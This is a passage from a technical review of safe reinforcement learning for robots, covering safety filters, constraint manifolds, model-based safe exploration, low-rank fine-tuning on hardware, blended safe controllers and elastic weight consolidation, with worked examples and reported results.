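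*Physical AI* adds that, even with a correct formula, a filter needs current estimates of the robot's state, must finish its calculation before each control deadline, and needs a fallback for when the calculation fails. If the position reading is 0.1 seconds old, a robot moving toward the wall at 1.41 m/s is already 14 centimetres closer than the filter assumes.

### How a filter can hold back learning

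One objection is that filters restrict exploration. A robot with the k = 1 barrier never approaches the wall at 1.4 m/s, so it can't discover that this would save time. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* that a filter can restrict a humanoid's behaviour so severely that the robot fails to find new or efficient ways of moving.

Filters can also remove information from the training data. Suppose a filter caps the robot's speed at 1.41 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1.5, 2 or 3 m/s, the robot moves at 1.41 m/s and receives the same reward, so nothing in the data shows that 1.5 was nearly right and 3 was far off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

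The effect of aliasing depends on where engineers put the filter. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the training algorithm sees only proposed actions and their results. A second network, the critic, has to learn from experience that all proposed speeds above the cap are equally good. Engineers can also make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate how changes in the proposed action affect the final one. Changes above the cap have no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to improve the policy. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in this second arrangement. With suitable remedies, however, the second arrangement matched or outperformed the first in a range of environments.

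The third objection is that a policy trained without a filter may keep heading for a limit while the filter keeps pulling it back, which produces a jerky motion called chattering. One response, described in *Safety with Agency* (2025), is to give the robot's planner a prediction of what the filter will do. Another is to train the policy with the filter in place.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested that approach on a small Crazyflie drone, in simulation and in reality. They made three changes to ordinary training. The filter corrected every action, each episode began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe, and the reward included a penalty for corrections:

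$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, which is now larger for a proposal of 3 m/s than for one of 1.5 m/s. This restores the information that aliasing removes. Together, the changes eliminated violations during training and reduced chattering. The drone also learned from less data and performed better in the end. When the filter was switched on, a policy trained without it followed its flight path poorly, while one trained with it flew more smoothly.

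### Why filtering need not lower the final reward

In a paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the reward a robot can eventually reach. They compare two learning problems.

In the safety-critical problem, the robot must avoid failure with probability 1 and may choose only safe actions, which are those certain to keep it in the largest safe set. In the filtered problem, the policy may output any action, but the filter φ maps each action a in state s to φ(s, a) before the robot acts. The next state and the reward depend on the corrected action. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes one that was already safe.

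The argument compares the best total reward available from each state. In the filtered problem, this value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

where s′ follows the corrected action. In the safety-critical problem, it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

The two maximums are equal. Suppose the robot at the wall can choose 0.5, 1, 1.4 or 2 m/s, and the filter turns 2 into 1.4. The maximum in the filtered problem is then over the results of 0.5, 1, 1.4 and 1.4, and the repeated option doesn't change it. The same holds in every state, because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no others. Since the discount factor γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best total rewards are the same in both problems.

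The full proof in the longer version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also covers policies that are close to optimal. If a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, then its reward when run through the same filter is within ε of the best safe policy's, and the policy needs no information about the filter.

This answers much of the objection about exploration, because a perfect filter blocks only actions that no completely safe policy could take. It also explains why chattering need not limit the final result. A policy trained with the filter is rewarded for the corrected actions, so if jerky motion lowers the reward, training will reduce it. The policy may still propose unsafe actions whose corrected versions work well, so the filter has to stay on. A penalty on corrections can discourage such proposals without lowering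 the best achievable reward, since the policy can always avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself.

Aliasing can still slow learning. The theorem concerns the reward after training converges, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. The theorem also compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. If the highest-scoring behaviour is dangerous, a filter must lower the reward.

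The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **A perfect filter exists.** Building one requires the exact largest safe set, which engineers can calculate only for small problems.
- **Training starts inside the safe set.** From any state outside it, no policy can avoid failure with certainty.
- **The robot's dynamics and the reward do not change,** and the reward is bounded.
- **The learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems** and explores enough when the filter is on. Proofs of convergence exist for some simple algorithms but usually do not cover large neural networks.

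These assumptions determine which kinds of adaptability the theorem supports. Engineers can reuse one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. But a change to the robot's body can make the filter unsafe or too strict. If the brakes in the wall example wear down to 1 m/s², the safe speed at 0.5 metres falls to 1 m/s. The old filter still allows 1.41 m/s, and from that speed the robot now needs a metre to stop, so it would hit the wall. If new brakes slowed the robot at 3 m/s², 1.73 m/s would be safe, but the old filter would still limit it to 1.41 m/s. Some filters accept new limits while the robot is running, but the theorem assumes a fixed filter.

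### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall.

Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety value function that neural networks had learned in the simulator. The value-based filter checked the learned value at each step and applied the fallback if the car seemed to be in danger. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It allowed the action only if the simulated car slowed almost to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

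The experiments compared the filtered policies with CPO and with unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm also used to train the filtered policies. In the unfiltered SAC runs, a violation ended the episode, so the car lost any later reward. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Reward on Goal | Reward on Circle |
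|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | About equal to the value-based filter | Highest, and reached soonest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | About equal to the rollout-based filter | Similar to SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Most on Circle, second-most on Goal | No higher than with a filter | Similar to the value-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second-most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, but matched SAC with longer training |

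The value-based filter failed occasionally because its network's estimates were wrong for some states. The rollout-based filter could safely use a poor fallback policy because it checked the result of each manoeuvre before relying on it. On Circle, the rollout-based filter may have sped up learning by keeping the car away from the wall and concentrating its practice on useful driving. The effect was smaller on Goal because the car could often reach its target without going near an obstacle.

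The zero violations depended on a simulator that predicted the car's motion correctly. A real robot's filter would have to allow for errors in its model. The count also leaves out any violations during the fallback policy's earlier training, which took two million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task itself. Oh and colleagues tuned the value-based filter's threshold by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best combination of reward and violations. CPO may have been at a disadvantage because its networks had 64 units per layer, while the others had 256.

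### Training with a filter and running without one

Yang and colleagues use a barrier filter during training but remove it before the robot starts work. They consider run-time filters a poor fit for humanoids, which have noisy sensors, limited computing power and little time for each decision. Their method, CBF-RL, is therefore meant to teach the policy to propose safe actions without the filter.

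In each simulated step, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter replaces it if necessary, and the robot carries out the result. With a single barrier, a short formula gives the closest permitted velocity, so thousands of robots can train in parallel without solving an optimisation problem at every step. The program then adds a safety term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min(m,\,0) + e^{-\lVert v_{\text{proposed}}-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1$$

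Here m is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the barrier rule, and is negative if the proposal breaks it. The constant σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the size of the correction. In the wall example, with k = 1, σ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.5 m/s, the penalty is 0.14 for a proposal of 0.6 m/s, 1.13 for a proposal of 1 m/s, and zero for a safe proposal. The policy therefore learns how far to change its proposal, even though the robot moves at 0.5 m/s in both unsafe cases.

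Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used during training | Success with a filter at run time | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

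A policy trained with only the filter depended on it completely. When the filter was removed, the policy did worse than one trained with no safety measures, probably because it had never experienced the results of the unsafe actions it proposed. Nearly all of the success without a filter came from the safety reward. Adding the filter to the safety reward during training raised success by less than one percentage point, although it prevented violations during training and sped up learning. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, the gain grew to about four points, from 87.6% to 91.7%.

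Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when it was commanded to move into them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them. For this task, the barrier function measured the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a robot using a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet on them and stumbled. These were demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware.

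The filter guarantees that every executed action satisfies the barrier rule, whatever the network outputs, provided the model is accurate and a permitted action exists. Without the filter, safety depends on how well the network handles situations that did not occur in training. In the navigation test, the failure rate rose from 1% to 7.3% when the filter was removed.

The guarantee during training was limited. Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous time stays approximately safe in a simulator that moves in small time steps, and that the error vanishes as the steps get shorter. But their proof models the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, while a real humanoid, like the robot at the wall, needs time to slow down.

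### Reshaping actions so that all of them are safe

Another approach redefines the policy's actions so that it can choose any of them safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents ATACOM, which uses a formula to convert each action the policy chooses into a safe movement. ATACOM needs neither a backup policy nor a search for the nearest safe action.

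The safety limits take the form k(s) ≤ 0. For each limit, the program adds a slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left, so that

$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. A robot that moves along the surface stays safe, because μ cannot be negative. At each step, the program computes which directions lie along the surface and treats the policy's action as a choice among them. One further term cancels any motion that would by itself carry the robot over a limit, and another pulls the robot back if it has left the surface.

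At the wall, suppose the robot can set its velocity directly. A command u towards the wall then produces the speed

$$v = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u$$

where μ is the clearance. The designer chooses α, a function that is zero at the limit and grows with distance from it. Liu and colleagues compare a linear version, α = βμ, with an exponential one, α = e^(βμ) − 1. The table shows how fast the robot moves when the policy commands 1 m/s.

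| Clearance | Linear, β = 1 | Linear, β = 4 | Exponential, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.89 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

Different commands still produce different speeds, so this example has no aliasing. The exponential version interferes little until the robot is close to its limit. In simulated navigation, settings that distorted the actions less led to better learning, while the most cautious one kept the robot from reaching its target in time. With every setting, the robot avoided hitting the obstacle during training. But a function that rises steeply near the limit requires the robot to update its actions more often.

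A robot that controls its acceleration needs a different rule. Its acceleration does not immediately change its distance from the wall, so no choice of action can satisfy a rule about distance alone. Liu and colleagues instead use a rule that links speed to distance, as a barrier function does. They write that making such rules account for how hard the robot can brake remains an open problem.

The robot provably stays on the manifold, or returns to it from nearby, if the model is exact and some available action can always satisfy the limits. If disturbances are bounded, the violation is also bounded. In one simulation, ten obstacles moved along fixed paths at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 58% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and 24% when it treated the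 obstacles as stationary.

The main hardware test was air hockey. A seven-jointed KUKA arm had to hit a puck into a goal while obeying 21 limits on its joints and on its distance from the table. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% on the real table, where the arm and the puck moved differently. The policy then trained on the real table for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back in place. Its success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. The largest violation of those limits measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

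The safety limits therefore left the robot enough freedom to adapt to the real table. Progress was uneven, and after 500 episodes the robot played worse than at the start. It also hit the puck more slowly than the planning program (0.97 m/s versus 1.23 m/s) because its reward favoured accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that the method checks only single steps, so a robot among several moving obstacles can still get trapped.

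### Restricting only movement towards a limit

ATACOM slows the robot both as it approaches a limit and as it moves away. With the linear function and β = 1, a robot 0.5 metres from its limit moves at only 0.45 m/s when the policy commands 1 m/s away from that limit. The robot is therefore slow to leave the places where it has the least freedom to act.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by calculating how each proposed action would change the robot's distance from every limit. The program ignores the limits that the action would move the robot away from and applies the ATACOM formula to the rest. The robot at the wall can then back away at the full 1 m/s. The original safety guarantee still holds if the model and the limits are exact.

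They tested the change on simulated air hockey, with the KUKA arm and with a simpler flat arm, and on a drone that followed a moving target around a large cylinder. Each experiment used 15 random seeds. The robots learned faster than with the original method on all tasks, and their final performance was better overall. Violations stayed close to zero and were generally no more frequent than with the original method, except early in training, when the robots moved more freely. Faster movement may also have caused small violations on the KUKA arm, because the safety model left out its motor torques and low-level controller.

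For a version that learns its limits from data, directional constraints helped when the flat arm controlled its velocity but made no clear difference when the arm controlled its acceleration.

Magliano and colleagues also trained policies without enforcing the safety limits. On the KUKA arm, unrestricted SAC failed to learn the task, so there was no baseline for comparison. On the drone and the acceleration-controlled flat arm, its policies performed better, partly by breaking the limits. The policies with directional constraints came close to that performance while staying almost entirely within the limits.

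## How can a robot go on learning on its own hardware without damage?

The air hockey arm could practise safely on a real table because engineers know the geometry of an arm and a table precisely. Robots that walk, jump or balance are harder to protect, because nobody has an exact model of how a foot meets the ground.

### Why a policy from simulation needs adjusting

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months on hardware. Engineers therefore train the policy in simulation and only correct it on the real robot, but the correction can be large. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a four-legged Unitree Go2 whose policy had been trained without them. When they commanded it to walk backwards at 0.3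 m/s, it reached only 0.1 m/s.

Engineers can prepare a policy for such surprises through domain randomisation, which means varying friction, mass, delays and other properties at random during simulated training. This tends to make the policy cautious. Suppose the robot at the wall again has 0.5 metres of clearance, and its simulated brakes vary between 1 and 3 m/s². If the policy can't tell which brakes it has, it must keep to 1 m/s, the safe speed for the weakest ones. A real robot with brakes of 2 m/s² could safely drive at 1.41 m/s, so the policy makes it almost a third slower than necessary. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, describe randomised policies as overly conservative for this reason. Tsuruhara and colleagues add that engineers have to specify the range of variation in advance, which for footwear means guessing the shape, weight and grip of every shoe.

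A safety estimate learned in simulation has the same weakness. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the robot will approach the wall too fast to stop. An error in the policy usually just reduces the reward, but an error in the safety estimate can wreck the robot while the filter detects no danger. Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the boundary of the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because the simulation didn't match the real robot's contact with the ground, so they set the boundary by hand.

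### Exploring with an uncertain model

A robot can also learn a model of its own motion from real data, provided the model includes a measure of its uncertainty. The robot then acts only where even the worst plausible outcome predicted by the model is safe.

Suppose the wall robot's data show only that its brakes deliver between 1 and 3 m/s². Assuming the lowest value, it may drive at 1 m/s. After braking from that speed several times, the robot has a good estimate of its braking at low speed, but a less certain one for harder stops, where the tyres might slip. If the lowest plausible value for harder stops is now 1.6 m/s², the robot may drive at 1.26 m/s. Stopping from there gives it data about still higher speeds, so the safe region grows as the uncertainty shrinks.

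*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an algorithm with a proof. Its model gives a best estimate μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. A model f is plausible if it stays within a fixed multiple of σ from μ everywhere. Let Q be the set of plausible models. In each episode of its first stage, the program chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in Q} J_c(\pi,f') \le d$$

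where J_c is the expected total cost and d the budget. The robot goes where it expects to learn most, but only with policies that meet the budget under every plausible model. After a set number of episodes, the program switches to maximising the task reward under the same constraint.

The first stage ignores the task reward because the best policy may lie outside the region initially known to be safe. A wall robot that maximized only reward might settle at 1 m/s and never collect the data needed to show that 1.26 m/s is safe.

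A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, every policy the robot runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the reward also comes close to the best that the robot can reach by expanding its safe region step by step, which may be lower than that of the best safe policy overall. If a fast gait is safe but every gait between it and the current one would make the robot fall, the robot never finds the fast gait.

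The proof assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe policy, because learning without failure requires some form of prior knowledge. It also assumes that the robot's motion is smooth, with a known bound on how complicated it can be. Smoothness is a poor assumption for a robot whose feet strike the ground, since each impact changes its motion abruptly. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

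In simulation, ActSafe learned to swing up a pendulum from ten episodes of exploration without any safety violations. A version that relied on the model's best estimate broke the safety limits but reached a higher reward. The limits sped up learning on a cart-pole task, in which a cart has to balance a hinged pole. When rewards were rare, ActSafe solved the task after a million steps of exploration, while an explorer without safety limits needed 1.25 million because it spent time on states that were useless for the task.

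For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the exact uncertainty with the disagreement among several neural networks. They multiplied this disagreement by a tuned weight and added it to the cost, so the proof no longer applies. Because a randomly initialised network cannot predict danger, they first gave every method 200,000 steps of practice with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. At 50 steps a second, that would be more than an hour of unprotected driving. After this practice, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the competing methods and slightly less reward than the best of them.

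A simulator can replace unprotected practice on the real robot. In one test, a simulated robot trained for 300,000 steps and then continued with different motor gearing and floor damping, as if it had moved to real hardware. The transfer was not always safe without pessimism, which kept the robot safe but sometimes made it do less well at its task.

### A filter that loosens as the data grow

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned model to build a safety filter. "Dyna-style" means that most of the training takes place in imagined runs, which the learned model generates. The method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

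1. The program trains seven neural networks on all the real data so far. Where they disagree strongly, it treats the model as unreliable.
2. It trains a filter in imagined runs. The filter splits the possible actions in each state into allowed and forbidden ones. It earns 1 point for every step in which the robot is safe and the model reliable. If either condition fails, it loses 100 points and the run ends. A small penalty discourages it from forbidding more than it has to.
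3. It trains a new control policy behind the filter, partly in imagined runs and partly through 40,000 steps in the real environment, which supply data for the next round.

Leaving the well-modelled region counts as a failure, so the early filter keeps the robot close to states the model already covers. New data enlarge that region and let the next filter allow more actions. In a cart-pole check, every prediction inside the region was accurate. The model was also accurate well outside it, so the filter forbade some actions it could have allowed.

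Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart-pole, which had to race to a goal near the end of its track, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Dyna-SAuR failed at most a hundredth as often as the competing methods, and at most once per training run on the cart-pole. It earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about as much as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on Walker, but a similar method without a filter earned more on both. Reward on Walker also stopped improving, which the researchers link to the difficulty of enlarging the reliable region when a robot has many joints.

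The failure count leaves out the data collection that the method needs before it starts. A noisy controller collected this data without safety constraints, taking 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker. At 50 steps a second, 4 million steps take 22 hours. Walker's figure is so high because the filter has to predict the effect of a wide range of actions in each state, and Walker's actions have six components. A company could use logs from robots already at work, but logs of careful operation contain few of the unusual actions the model has to learn about.

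Neither ActSafe nor Dyna-SAuR controlled a real robot in these studies, but related methods have. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite set of plausible models and requires each policy to meet the constraints in all of them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the robot explore optimistically but hands control to a cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction looks unsafe. In training, a handover ends the episode, so the robot learns to avoid handovers wherever it can safely get more reward on its own. Both papers prove safety during learning under their assumptions and report tests on hardware.

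### SLowRL: a small correction and a way to recover

SLowRL limits how much of the policy can change and has a second policy ready to rescue the robot. It doesn't need a model that predicts danger.

The policy from simulation stays frozen. Beside each layer of the network, Daneshmand and colleagues add a small trainable part called a low-rank adapter, a technique from the fine-tuning of large language models. If x is the input to a layer and W₀ its frozen weights, the layer now computes

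$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\,BAx$$

before its usual nonlinear step. A and B are trainable matrices, α is a fixed scale, and ρ is the rank, which sets how many independent corrections the adapter can make. At rank 1, A has a single row, so Ax is one number, a weighted sum of the inputs. B then adds a multiple of that number to each output. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 512. Training starts with B at zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it did in simulation.

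The critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, also needs adapters. When it was kept frozen, its predictions still reflected the simulator's physics, and the policy failed to learn a good gait. The frozen critic's final prediction error was almost 30 times that of an adapted critic.

A trigger checks the robot's state at every step. If the body is about to tilt beyond a set angle, the trigger switches control from the learning policy to a recovery policy, whose only function is to bring the robot from almost any recoverable position back to a stable stance. The recovery policy learned this in simulation, starting from a wide range of positions, with random masses, friction and pushes, and with a large penalty for failing. Randomisation makes the policy cautious, but that matters little because recovery doesn't have to be fast. The policy also doesn't depend on the task,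 so the same one can protect both a trotting and a jumping robot.

The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four fine-tuning runs per method on a Unitree Go2.

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no safety mechanism | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with trigger and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

These figures probably come from a second simulator, although the paper doesn't state this. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac, and fine-tuned them in another with different physics, MuJoCo, before moving to the real robot. The table includes trotting and unprotected fine-tuning, which are both missing from the hardware results. The paper's text also differs from the table, giving 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with full fine-tuning and the safety mechanism. It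 reports no failures at all for SLowRL, although the table lists two for jumping.

If the table is right, the trigger and recovery policy removed about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping, and restricting the update removed most of the rest. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update filters out destabilising changes. Consistent with this, the difference between successive actions fell by 89% during SLowRL's trotting runs, compared with 39% under full fine-tuning. But they didn't test the adapter without the recovery policy, so the adapter's separate contribution is unknown. They also deliberately started from a fragile policy, which probably raised the failure counts for full fine-tuning.

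A jumping robot may be harder to protect because it has nothing to push against in the air. Eisele and colleagues make a similar point about Walker, which breaks its height limit if it jumps too high. Once it has left the ground, no action can prevent the violation. A trigger that responds to tilt can likewise act too late.

In the second simulator, SLowRL also recovered the original performance faster than full fine-tuning, taking 38% less time for trotting and 55% less for jumping. Daneshmand and colleagues found that full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same rate with and without the safety mechanism. This suggests that the mechanism didn't slow learning, but it doesn't support their claim that part of SLowRL's gain came from the mechanism reducing the time wasted on falls.

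The hardware test on the real Go2 covered only the jump, with 60 minutes of fine-tuning and a motion-capture system to measure the robot's position and speed. SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same safety mechanism levelled off near −15. The paper reports no failure counts for these runs, so the test supports its claim about learning speed but not its claim about falls.

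### Is a restricted update a loss of adaptability?

A frozen policy with a rank-1 adapter can express far fewer behaviours than a policy whose weights can all change. If the robot needs a movement outside that range, training the adapter will not produce it. Daneshmand and colleagues tested on flat floors and expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank.

On flat floors, though, a higher rank didn't help, and it added more directions of change to estimate from the same noisy data. Among adapters of ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, the rank-1 adapter recovered the original performance fastest in 75 minutes of training, and the larger ones had not overtaken it after 230 minutes.

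Tsuruhara and colleagues compared a restricted update directly with full fine-tuning. Their method keeps a network of about 190,000 parameters frozen and trains about 5,600 new ones. Most of these belong to a small network that rescales and shifts the signals in the policy's last hidden layer, depending on what the robot senses:

$$h' = \big(1 + 0.5\tanh u\big)\,h + 0.5\tanh v$$

Here h is the original signal, and u and v are the small network's outputs. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training can reduce or increase a signal by at most half and shift it by at most 0.5. The remaining new parameters apply a fixed linear correction to the final actions, for example to account for the extra height of a shoe.

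They simulated a Go2 in four kinds of footwear: curved soles, skates, and Japanese *geta* sandals with one or two supports. Without adjustment, the robot reached 18% to 39% of its barefoot speed in the commanded direction and fell in 55% of trials. After 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of walking, the restricted method averaged 107% of the barefoot speed, compared with 98% for full fine-tuning. Falls dropped to 6%, although the fine-tuning reward measured only how well the robot followed its commands. On the real robot in ordinary shoes, backward speed rose from 0.10 to 0.25 m/s.

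How well the robot adapts also depends on which parts of the policy can change. In simulation, the robot wearing ordinary flat shoes started at 67% of its barefoot speed. The linear correction alone left it at 65%, the rescaling alone raised it to 79%, and the two together raised it to 93.5%. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise found that adapters in every layer worked better than one in the output layer alone.

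These comparisons all give the robot a short time to learn. With unlimited practice, full fine-tuning should do at least as well as an adapter, because it can reproduce anything the adapter can. But a real robot's practice time is limited, so training only the adapter lets it achieve more after a modest change in its body or the floor. Engineers can also restore the original policy exactly by removing the adapter. Training only the adapter becomes a real disadvantage when the new conditions require a skill that the frozen policy never had.

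Tsuruhara and colleagues also restrict what the robot practises. Random speed commands would soon send it out of the room, so their program, SafeBox, picks random points inside a rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards them, more slowly as it gets close. The policy still receives ordinary speed commands and no information about the rectangle. SafeBox makes collisions with the walls less likely but does nothing to prevent falls.

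### Blending in a safe controller

SLowRL's trigger switches abruptly from one policy to another. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that such switches disrupt learning, because the robot's actions near the limit no longer depend on what the policy proposed. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions:

$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{learned}} + w\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

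The safe action comes from a controller that engineers design from a simplified model of the robot. The design calculation also gives a region of states that this controller can keep the robot inside. The margin m is 1 at the centre of the region and 0 at its edge. The safe controller's share of the action is w, and the program learns p, which determines how late the safe controller steps in.

| Margin m | Safe share, p = 1 | Safe share, p = 5 | Safe share, p = 25 |
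|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Until the safe controller takes over completely, different proposals still lead to different actions, which avoids aliasing. The blend also reduces the policy's exploratory variation, so the robot experiments less as it nears the edge. With a safe share of 60%, for example, the variation shrinks to 40% of its normal size.

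Training can make the robot rely less on the safe controller by raising p or by keeping the robot away from the edge. It can't remove the protection, because the safe controller's share at the edge is 100% for every value of p. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a method that chooses the mixture for reward alone, and that method's violations rose sharply as the safe controller's share fell.

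In one simulated test, the safe controller pulled a cart-pole towards the centre of its track, while the task rewarded a position 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. With abrupt switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors grew. With blending, the robot kept improving, and p rose as the target moved further from the centre, because the program had learned to give less weight to a safe controller that pulled away from the target.

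AutoSafe had no violations on four simulated tasks: the cart-pole, blood glucose control, a drone and a four-legged robot. The drone and the four-legged robot needed a stricter setting than the stated default to achieve this, in which the safe controller took full control once the margin had fallen to one half. At the default, each averaged one violation per training run. The stricter setting raised the drone's reward from 498 to 741 but cut the four-legged robot's from 3,485 to 2,015.

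Cao and colleagues tested the method on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, ran the policy at 50 actions a second, while a separate workstation trained it and sent updates. They report that over three runs the robot practised safely, improved at its task and relied less on the safe controller. A cart-pole is an easy case for this method because its motion is well understood and engineers can readily design a safe controller for it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model would limit how far a more complex robot could explore.

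## Does a robot that adapts to new conditions still respect its limits?

A robot that works for years has to adapt many times, and some changes later reverse. Suppose the brakes of the robot at the wall wear down and a mechanic then replaces them. The robot has to learn to drive more slowly and then return to its old speed, without ever hitting the wall.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network trained on tasks in sequence can abruptly lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Both skills use the same weights, and training on the new task changes weights that the old one needed. The new data contain no examples of the old task, so they don't reveal the damage.

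### How elastic weight consolidation protects old behaviour

The remedy that Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. Training on the new task minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here 𝓛_new is the training loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ measures how important the weight was to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

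To estimate Fᵢ, the program runs the old policy and records N actions:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A weight has a high Fᵢ if a small change to it would greatly alter the probabilities of those actions.

In a simple example, a policy has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with importance 10 and 0.1. Both are 0 after the old task. The new task's loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 solve it. The table compares three kinds of training with λ = 1.

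| Protection | First weight | Second weight | Sum (target 1) | Estimated damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Equal for both weights | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| EWC | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Protecting all weights equally leaves the new task less than half learned. EWC nearly solves the new task by changing the weight that the old task hardly used. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in image recognition. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, and it learned to play several of them with EWC but never more than one without it.

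EWC has a safety weakness because Fᵢ is an average over recorded actions. If one action in 1,000 is an emergency stop, a weight that affects only emergency stops gets very low importance. EWC mainly protects what the old policy did often, whether or not it was safe.

### Three requirements at once

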